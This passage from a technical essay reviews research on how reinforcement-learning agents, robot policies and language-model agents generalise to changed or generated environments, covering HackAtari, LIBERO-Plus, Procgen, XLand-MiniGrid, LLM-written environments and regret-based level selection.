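They compared six standard agents (DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, i-DQN and MDQN) on 17 games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames on the original game and then played 30 episodes of each version without further training. For 15 of the games, people recruited online practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in the set-up and 134 in the results. The first figure is probably correct, because according to an appendix 160 people completed the study and the analysis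 kept 128 of them.

The table shows scores before and after the change for people and two of the agents.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
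| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| BankHeist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated the relative change after subtracting what random play earns:

$$\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{\left|M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}\right|}$$

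Here $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score of random play, which is about −21 in both versions of Pong. PPO therefore lost about 85% on Pong, while people gained about 55%.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, and the others generally lost more. The count of 10 matches the published scores only if it includes Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. That result is a loss under the formula because random play scores 90 on that variation.

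In the two games where people did worse, the variations weren't clear simplifications. The BankHeist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, though it also raises the reward for robbing a bank. The Ms. Pac-Man variation uses a new maze that isn't obviously easier than the old one. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer worked. People's performance on Ms. Pac-Man still dropped much less than the agents' did.

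People may have scored better on the variations partly because of practice, since everyone played the variation last. They had played for less than half an hour before the change, whereas the agents' 200 million frames of training equal about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A control group that played the original game twice would have shown how much people improve from practice alone. Practice can't explain why the agents' scores collapsed, but it weakens the evidence that every variation is easier than the original game.

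Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw image, and these were much less sensitive to colour. When the player in Boxing was red, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 with the normal image but stayed at 96 with only simple masks marking the objects. Masks also helped with the lazy opponent in Pong, where the score fell only from 19 to 12. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over object properties, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Other changes to the rules still caused large losses, and every object-based agent scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies.

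### Robot policies that repeat a familiar movement

LIBERO is a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup". The policies are vision-language-action models, most of which learned from recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven features of the tests one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the ten models.

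| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **97.1** | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | **59.7** | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 6.6 | **50.3** |
| Wording of the instruction | **81.5** | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | **85.8** | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | **92.4** | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | **79.4** | 25.3 |
| Object layout | **77.1** | 70.4 | 34.3 |

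The models score within three points of one another on the standard test but up to 55 points apart once the camera moves. Some of the changes are bigger than "modest", the word Fei and colleagues use for them. The camera can move up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its normal distance.

The small effect of new wording is the most misleading result in the table, because OpenVLA-OFT can often succeed without understanding the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the robot often carried out the original task. The scene had always been enough to identify the task, so the model had little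 reason to use the instruction.

Object position was another shortcut. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several models' performance, but moving the target object reduced it sharply, apparently because the models had learned to reach for a location rather than a particular object.

Training on varied scenes helped with some features more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

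Newer policies do far better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that, without extra training for the changed conditions, succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus episodes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy with an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, with 96.2% for changed starting poses and 91.2% for reworded instructions, though large changes of viewpoint remain a weakness. A policy that ignores instructions could also do well when they are reworded, so only a test that changes the requested object would show whether the policy follows them.

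### Language models on less familiar problems

Developers also use RL to improve language models, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the usual benchmarks can detect a model that has merely adapted to one kind of problem. The researchers first used RL to train one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the training questions of the MATH benchmark and another on its test questions. On the test, the first copy scored 74.04% and the second 74.00%. With supervised training on written solutions, by contrast, models that had seen the test questions had a large advantage.

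Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training and test questions are too similar for the test to measure generalisation. Another possible explanation for the result is that this kind of RL teaches the model few new answers, even when it is trained on the test questions, because it rewards answers the model can already produce some of the time.

Their next experiment is closer to moving the coin. They pooled 44,785 problems and trained the models on 2,000 with similar content. They compared each trained model with its untrained version on five sets of 80 problems, ordered by how much the content differed from the training problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

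| Model | Most similar | Second | Third | Fourth | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The gains shrink steadily with distance and finally become losses. A loss of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the losses are less certain than the shrinking of the gains. A test limited to similar problems would have shown only the gains.

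Chen, Zhang and colleagues also rewrote problems to state an unusual rule, such as a different order of arithmetic operations. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one. In an example they analysed, the model applied the normal order anyway. In a check of 50 problems, about 95% were solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the experiment didn't include the untrained models, so it doesn't show that RL caused this behaviour.

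### A shortcut or poor adaptation?

A lower score after a change doesn't by itself prove that an agent used a shortcut. The agent may have learned the intended skill but act erratically when the image looks unfamiliar. The changed task may also be harder, or it may offer so little reward that no agent of this kind could learn it.

One answer is to record what the agent does after the change. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. An agent that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin still has its skills. Similarly, the robot that picks up soup when asked for sauce competently completes a task other than the one in the instruction.

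Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal version of this test. It compares how well two kinds of model explain the agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. In a small grid world, paths to the wrong goal had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for aimless paths that imitated a loss of skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

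Testing people addresses a different explanation, that the changed task is harder. It can't rule out erratic behaviour, because an easier game can still contain images the agent has never seen. It also can't show that the new version is easier to learn by trial and error. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) provide a control for this in an earlier study, *HackAtari*. They trained some PPO agents on the original games and others directly on the variations, for 10 million frames each.

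| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Original agent, variation | Agent trained on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing with one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, PPO can learn the variation, so the original agent's failure comes from what it learned in the original game. In Pong, a shortcut is the best explanation, given the earlier evidence about the opponent's paddle. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent may have memorised one maze.

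In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents that trained on the variation scored zero. Kangaroo gives points for punching enemies, so without them an agent must climb a long way before it earns anything. Removing the enemies makes the game safer for a person who knows the goal, but it leaves PPO with almost no feedback to learn from. The original agent's score of zero shows that it never learned to reach the end of the level reliably, but it isn't good evidence that the agent relied on a shortcut.

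The StarCraft experiment avoids the problem because its blind policies trained and played on the same battles, so they had nothing new to adapt to. Their success shows directly that those battles don't require observation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues control for difficulty by giving the trained and untrained models the same problems. Harder problems could still leave less room for improvement, but they wouldn't by themselves make the trained model worse than the untrained one.

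Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a score doesn't always need to know why a policy failed. A robot that fails when the camera moves is unsuitable for a building where cameras move, whether it relied on a shortcut or couldn't process the new view. If the camera is fixed in place, neither problem matters. The cause matters mainly to developers, who have to decide what to change in training.

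### A procedure for checking

The first step is to list the variables that never change and those that closely track the goal or the best action. A designer can find both by generating a thousand levels and recording every variable the simulator stores. The list should include starting positions, colours, camera settings, opponents' behaviour, and the proportions of different objects, which are easy to overlook. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, the agents kept collecting more than they could use.

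The designer should then vary one feature at a time and leave the rest unchanged. With seven features, this takes seven changed versions, whereas testing every combination takes 127. The designer also needs versions that separate features that coincide, like the coin and the wall. Some combinations are also worth testing. If one change preserves 80% of normal success and another preserves 70%, the two together would preserve 56% if they acted independently. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts.

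The next step is to test a baseline agent that lacks the relevant information. Its results show how often an agent succeeds by accident on changed levels, as with the invisible coin, and whether ordinary levels require that information. A fully blind policy is especially useful because it can reveal a problem with a feature that nobody listed.

Finally, people should attempt both versions, with half of them starting on the changed one so that practice doesn't favour either. A new agent should also train with the feature varied. For the offices with a lamp above every exit, the results might look like this:

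| Test (invented results) | Lamps above exits | Lamps elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 92% | 41% |
| Robot that can see neither exits nor lamps | 38% | 38% |
| New robot, trained with lamps in varied places | 91% | 90% |
| People steering the robot | 96% | 95% |

The original robot does barely better than the blind one when the lamps are away from the exits. The results for people and for the new robot show that the changed offices are no harder and can be learned. Recordings can then show why the original robot fails. If it drives straight to a lamp and waits there, it has learned to find lamps. If it turns in circles whenever an exit has no lamp, it may have learned what an exit is but be unable to handle the unfamiliar view.

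## Generating more varied tasks

When designers vary tasks by hand, they can change only the features they think of, such as the distance between lamps and exits. Researchers rely less on this foresight when they write programs that generate levels and vary many features at once. These programs range from hand-written game generators to language models that write whole environments. All of them still keep some of the designer's decisions, because any feature a generator doesn't vary is the same in every level it produces.

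### Procgen's generated games

Atari agents meet nearly the same situations in every episode, so a high score may come from a memorised sequence of moves. To prevent this, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 arcade-style games that each have their own level generator. A seed number determines the layout, the images, and the positions and timing of enemies, so a new seed gives a new level.

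The games had to meet eight criteria:

| Criterion | How the games meet it |
|---|---|
| High diversity | Generators vary as much as each game's basic design allows |
| Fast evaluation | Baseline agents make significant progress in 200 million steps, and one processor core runs thousands of steps per second |
| Tunable difficulty | Each game has an easy and a hard distribution of levels, and the easy one needs about an eighth of the computing |
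| Solvable levels | The designers believe that more than 99% of levels have a solution |
| Vision and motor control | Success depends mainly on spotting the important objects and reacting to them |
| Shared interface | All games use the same 15 actions and 64-by-64 colour images |
| Tunable exploration | Standard agents can learn the games, but eight games also have a hand-picked level where reward is very hard to find |
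| Tunable memory | The normal games need little memory, but some have variants that need much more |

Agents must be able to make progress on the games within 200 million steps, which ties the games' difficulty to particular agents. Cobbe and colleagues call the number arbitrary. It follows the Atari precedent, and training for that many steps takes about 24 hours of GPU time per game. Their standard agent is PPO with a fairly large network. A smaller network that is common in Atari research almost completely failed to train, and the Rainbow algorithm learned nothing useful until Cobbe and colleagues changed how it trains. A designer who had calibrated the suite with either of these would presumably have made easier games.

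Reference agents also affect the scoring, because Procgen rescales each game's return $R$ before averaging:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

The lower reference, $R_{\min}$, is the return of a policy trained with its observations masked. On CoinRun this blind policy earns 5 of the 10 possible points, so an agent that averages 7.5 gets a normalised score of 0.5. For two games, StarPilot and FruitBot, Cobbe and colleagues couldn't easily work out the highest practical return, so they set $R_{\max}$ to PPO's return after 8 billion steps, forty times the usual training.

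To find out how many levels an agent needs, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million steps, and tested it on new levels. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on their own levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised the score on the training levels too, whereas in supervised learning, more training data usually lowers training performance. The researchers think a varied set works as a curriculum, in which practice on some levels helps with others.

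The size of the gap therefore depends on how many training levels the designer allows. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 at the hard setting and 200 at the easy one. According to OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalise at all. The recommended 500 is close to that point, where a better method has room to outperform others. With 100,000 training levels, most methods would probably have small gaps.

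Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, as in many Atari games. An agent moved to the next level after each success, and any failure ended the episode. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests with levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Generated levels can still all share a property that affects which policies succeed. In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze built with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with walls around every cell, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. A policy that always follows the wall on one side will therefore find the cheese in every maze, given enough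 time. In a building with a ring of corridors, the same policy can circle the outer wall forever. Testing on more seeds wouldn't reveal this weakness because the generator never produces a maze with a loop.

### Why a seed doesn't explain a failure

Kirk and colleagues distinguish generators that accept only a seed from those that let a researcher set each factor directly. Suppose an agent fails on seed 17 and succeeds on seed 18. Level 17 might have more saws, a wider chasm and a darker background, and no seed changes just one of these. With a seed-only generator, a researcher can control only the number of training levels, and must label the levels by hand or take the generator apart to learn which factor caused the failure. For instance, no seed would have moved CoinRun's coin away from the end of the level, so the researchers who tested this had to change the generator.

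Direct control also lets researchers test new combinations of familiar values. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 shows whether the agent can combine what it learned separately. With a seed-only generator, researchers can't easily check that such a combination never appeared in training.

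One easy improvement is to have the generator record the settings it used for each level, so that researchers can sort failures by factor. This works less well when factors vary together. In Leaper, a Procgen game based on Frogger, levels with more lanes of traffic also tend to have more lanes of water. If an agent fails on these levels, researchers may not be able to tell from the records whether the cars or the river caused the failures. Kirk and colleagues recommend a mixed approach in which the researcher sets the factors under study and a program generates the rest.

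### Combining rules in XLand-MiniGrid

Procgen varies the levels of games whose rules stay the same. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) generates the rules as well. The idea comes from DeepMind's XLand, but the worlds are small two-dimensional grids that run very fast. An agent can move, turn, pick up and put down objects, and open doors. Each task has a goal and a set of rules that turn objects into other objects, and the agent sees neither.

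One of the paper's tasks has these parts:

- **Goal:** a red circle must be next to the green circle.
- **Useful rule:** if the blue pyramid is next to the purple square, both disappear and a red circle takes their place.
- **Distractor rule:** if the purple square is next to the yellow circle, they turn into something useless.

The agent has to put a red circle beside the green circle, but the grid has no red circle at the start. To make one, the agent has to pick up the blue pyramid and put it down beside the purple square. It can then pick up the red circle that appears and put it beside the green circle. If it combines the purple square with the yellow circle first, it uses up the square and can't finish. The agent gets several trials with the same rules but new starting positions, so it can learn from such a mistake.

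The generator builds each task backwards. It draws a goal at random, then draws rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need. At the start of an episode, it places only the objects at the far end of this tree. It may also cut branches short and add distractors. Nikulin and colleagues generated at least a million distinct tasks at each of four settings:

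| Setting | Layers of useful rules | Most distractor rules | Most rules in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 4 | 18 |

A goal can need two objects, each object can need a rule, and each rule can need two more objects, so three layers of the tree contain up to $2+4+8=14$ useful rules. Adding four distractors brings the total to 18.

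The tasks have much more varied solutions than a set of mazes, but the designers still supplied the building blocks, which are 11 types of rule and 14 types of goal. Every rule depends on what the agent holds or on what is next to what, and always has the same effect. No task involves an opponent, a moving obstacle or an action that sometimes fails.

The results suggest that these building blocks affect how well agents generalize. Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent on about 300,000 tasks with only three types of goal: holding an object, standing next to one, and putting two objects side by side. They tested it on 4,096 tasks with other goals, such as moving an object to a particular position. It scored much lower than on the training goals, even at the trivial setting, which has no rules. A random split of the million tasks would have put every type of goal in both the training and test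 sets and hidden this drop.

### Environments written by language models

Language models can write the program for an environment, so designers don't need a fixed list of rules. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system that generates tasks in a loop. Given earlier tasks, a language model proposes a new one in plain words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A model then writes Python code for the world, the reward, the condition that ends the episode and a separate check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix it. The system also compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. An RL agent then trains on the remaining tasks.

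In one run that began with three hand-written task descriptions, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six. In a longer run of 200 rounds without agent training, the system wrote many tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers, although the starting descriptions contained no moving objects. Both runs used the same physics simulator, robot and six actions. The language model judged what was interesting based on its instructions and training, so human taste still influenced the results through the texts the model had learned from.

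The success check is a weak point if someone wants to use such tasks as a benchmark. In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements agreed with it 72.7% of the time. Suppose the people were right and the errors were equally common in both directions. A policy that truly succeeds with probability $p$ would then appear to succeed at a rate of

$$0.727\,p+0.273\,(1-p)$$

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score 68%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would score 50%. The checker's errors would shrink a difference of 40 points to 18.

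Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether practice on many tasks helps with new ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) tests this within a single game. Its method, DiCode, uses a language model to write training levels for Craftax, a survival game with crafting, combat and several underground floors. The code can change the starting equipment, the terrain, the strength of enemies and the goal. The system lets the agent play each level briefly and discards the level if its code crashes. A level that passes this check may still have an unreachable goal.

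The researchers tested agents on 1,024 new worlds from the ordinary game after 2 billion steps of training. DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55, 17% more than the best competing method. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best competitor, and sometimes defeated enemies that no other method's agents beat.

Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

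| Training levels | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.55 |
| New levels based on randomly chosen earlier ones | 46.44 |
| Much smaller language model | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Ordinary Craftax worlds only | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither earlier levels nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

The last row is the best evidence here on variety alone. A language model that kept writing new levels without feedback did no better than ordinary Craftax. The full method shows the model the agent's results and builds on earlier levels with high learnability, which the agent solves about half the time. The version without feedback lacked both the results and the earlier levels, so the experiment can't separate their contributions.

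The 17% gain was measured in ordinary Craftax worlds, so it is evidence about learning one difficult game and doesn't show that the agents would cope with another. The competing methods could vary only the terrain, while DiCode could give an agent better equipment or weaken its enemies. Part of its advantage may come from this extra control.

### A thousand environments for software tools

Companies want language models to operate software such as shops, calendars and customer databases, but letting a model make thousands of mistakes on a real service is impractical. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Agent World Model, a system that writes imitation services for training. They started with the names of 100 popular websites and asked a language model for more scenarios. Removing near-duplicates and capping the number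 per category left 1,000 scenarios.

For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designs a database that makes these tasks possible, fills it with invented records, and writes tools to read and change them. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments cost about $57.

The system runs each part as soon as it is generated and returns any error to the model for correction, up to five times. After an agent attempts a task, a program compares the database before and after, and a language model judges success from this comparison and the agent's actions. Adding the comparison improved results on one outside benchmark, where the mid-sized of the three trained models scored 65.9 with both the program and the language-model judge, 60.0 with the program alone and 55.5 with the judge alone.

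Many of the environments still contain errors. Wang and colleagues used two language models to check 100 of them. The models flagged bugs in 74% and 83% of the environments, and classified 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks as impossible because of those bugs. In training, an impossible task wastes time and may punish an agent for correct actions. In a benchmark made of the same tasks, a perfect agent would score only about 86 to 89%.

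Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks made by others. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and MCP-Universe uses real online tools. For comparison, they included models trained on EnvScaler, a separate set of 191 generated environments. There was no EnvScaler model of the largest size.

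| Model size and extra training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, none | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4 billion, EnvScaler | 54.1 | **29.0** | 4.5 |
| 4 billion, Agent World Model | **64.5** | 22.6 | **6.7** |
| 8 billion, none | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion, EnvScaler | 36.8 | **39.4** | 5.6 |
| 8 billion, Agent World Model | **65.9** | 33.5 | **11.2** |
| 14 billion, none | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
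| 14 billion, Agent World Model | **70.2** | **39.0** | **12.3** |

Agent World Model improved every model on every benchmark, although some of the gains are small. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model solved only one more task than before and the 8-billion-parameter model solved eight more. EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench at both sizes where the two can be compared. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because EnvScaler started from existing tasks that may overlap with that benchmark. Which method looks better therefore depends on the benchmark, since Agent World Model did much better on BFCLv3.

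The gains on BFCLv3 also depend on the kind of task. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and 1.1 points on those that need the most. The score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of the benchmark that checks whether a model invents a function call when it should make none. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to their reward, which always encouraged tool use. Their environments contain no requests that a model should refuse, and they also leave out logging in, browsing and conversation with a user.

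The gains may also come partly from the trained models' familiarity with the interface. All 1,000 environments connect to the model through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving language models access to tools. For the tests, Wang and colleagues adapted the outside benchmarks to the same protocol, which the trained models had already used for thousands of episodes.

### Does training carry over to other environments?

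*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on unfamiliar interfaces as well as unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves crafting items as in Minecraft, ALFWorld is a household described in text, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of the two models.

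| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |
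| Average change from training elsewhere | +3.9 | −0.1 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +10.6 |

Training the larger model in one environment raised its score there by an average of 41.5 points, but its scores in the other environments by only 3.4. The smaller model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. In five of the 20 pairings of different training and test environments, training lowered the larger model's score.

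Even the average of 3.4 points depends heavily on which environments Xi and colleagues included. Almost any training improved the score on BabyAI, which contributes about 62% of the total gain. Without BabyAI as a test, the average falls to 1.7 points. A designer could therefore make transfer look about twice as strong by adding one environment.

The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step of every level, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this shortcut, which plausibly explains the loss. In contrast, harder tasks in a familiar environment caused little trouble. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

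### A count of environments is not coverage

Papers often advertise a generator by the number of environments it can produce. This number can be enormous without much variety. The XLand-MiniGrid task above involves five named objects, and the generator has 70 to choose from, so there are

$$70\times69\times68\times67\times66\approx1.45\text{ billion}$$

ways to assign objects to the same puzzle. These versions are useful for preventing an agent from memorising that blue pyramids matter, but all of them have the same solution.

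What a user needs is *coverage*, the share of real situations that the generator can produce. With $q(\theta)$ again for probabilities in use and $w(\theta)$ for those in the benchmark,

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_{\theta:\,w(\theta)>0}q(\theta)$$

Mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm have no loops, so if 30% of the buildings where a robot will work have looping corridors, the mazes cover at most 70% of the buildings, no matter how many mazes there are. Coverage also doesn't measure how often each situation appears, so a generator can cover a common situation and still produce it far too rarely.

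Since designers seldom know $q$, they measure how much the environments differ from one another. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* and divide an environment's quality into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world. They find established ways to check correctness but far less research on evaluating the other three. Researchers use several measures of diversity, each of which can be misleading.

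Faldor and colleagues used a language model to turn each task's description and code into a list of numbers, reduced the list to two dimensions, and divided the map into a grid. They measured diversity as the number of cells that contained a task. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than versions without its archive or without its test of whether a task is interesting. Each version ran only three times, so even if every run of one version filled more cells than every run of another, the one-sided probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20. The map also reflects differences in text, and tasks with very different descriptions can require the same skill.

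Wang and colleagues measured the distance between pairs of environments in a similar numerical space and got an average of 0.34. A high average doesn't guarantee variety. A set of 500 copies of one shop and 500 copies of one bank would have an average of 0.40 if the shop and the bank were 0.8 apart.

**Categories.** Wang and colleagues also counted the topics that their environments cover, and the count kept rising as they added environments. A plain count ignores how evenly the environments are spread. The *effective number* of categories corrects for this:

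$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of environments in category $i$. If 900 of 1,000 environments are shops and the other 100 each have a category of their own, there are 101 categories but the effective number is only 1.2. This is a good reason to limit the size of each category, as Wang and colleagues did.

The transfer table from Xi and colleagues suggests a way to test how much variety an environment adds. If training in one environment also brings an agent to a high score in another, the second adds little variety for that agent. If the score barely moves, the two probably require different skills or have different interfaces. The test takes a lot of compute and its result depends on the agent, but it avoids counting a problem as new just because its description is new.

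### When matching the test conditions hurts

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found cases where an agent does better on a test after training under different conditions than after training under the test's own conditions. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basic strokes faster indoors, without wind, and then play better outdoors.

They rebuilt Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout as small grid games, so that they could calculate the probability of every possible move from one state to another. Before each game, they added random noise to these probabilities:

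$$T_\delta(i\to j)=\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the original probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ after a given action, $\delta_{ij}$ is the noise, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the factor $|S|$ keeps normal moves likely even in a game with many states. With noise, Pac-Man occasionally ends up somewhere the normal rules would not allow.

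Bono and colleagues then compared two kinds of agent in the noisy game, one trained in the noisy game and the other in the original. Each agent learned for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. On one Pac-Man grid, the agents trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. Agents trained in the original game also scored higher in several, but not all, of 60 variations of the three games. Some of these variations changed the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle instead of adding noise.

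The difference seems to depend on exploration. When both kinds of agent had tried much the same actions in the same states, the agents trained in the quiet game did as well or better. They did worse when they had missed situations that the other agents had explored.

No policy can outperform the best possible policy for the noisy game in that game, so the effect must come from how much an agent learns in limited time. Most of the experiments used simple algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and large networks may respond to noise differently. In Procgen, by contrast, more varied training levels often improved performance even on the training set. Variety can help an agent find rewards that it would miss on a single hard level, but it can also make learning harder.

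Designers therefore have a reason to fix only the test distribution and let each entrant choose how to train. Requiring every agent to train in the noisy game would have ruled out the better training method.

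## Choosing levels by how the agent performs on them

Entrants who may choose how they train can let a program pick the training levels. Most methods for unsupervised environment design (UED) use the agent's results so far to decide which levels it trains on next. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives two reasons for doing this rather than sampling levels at random. Random sampling requires arbitrary assumptions about the distribution of levels, and a random level is less likely to be useful for learning when the space of levels is larger. UED replaces the designer's training weights with a rule for scoring levels, and the choice of rule matters as much as the weights did. Researchers can also use similar rules to find levels on which a trained policy fails.

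### Why the hardest level is a poor choice

One simple rule is to train on the level where the agent's return is lowest. An *adversary*, a second program that earns more when the agent earns less, can learn to find such levels. But returns are lowest on levels that nobody can solve, as in these invented mazes:

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
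| Long detour | 0.10 | 0.80 | **0.70** |
| Goal behind solid walls | **0.00** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

This adversary picks the level with the walled-off goal, where the agent gets no reward whatever it does and so learns nothing. An adversary that maximises regret picks the level with the long detour instead, because regret on an unsolvable level is zero.

Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with the Hopper robot. An adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints, up to a limit that rose during training until it matched the robot's strength. Once it did, an adversary that minimised return kept the robot's return at zero for the rest of training, while one that maximised regret kept the task solvable.

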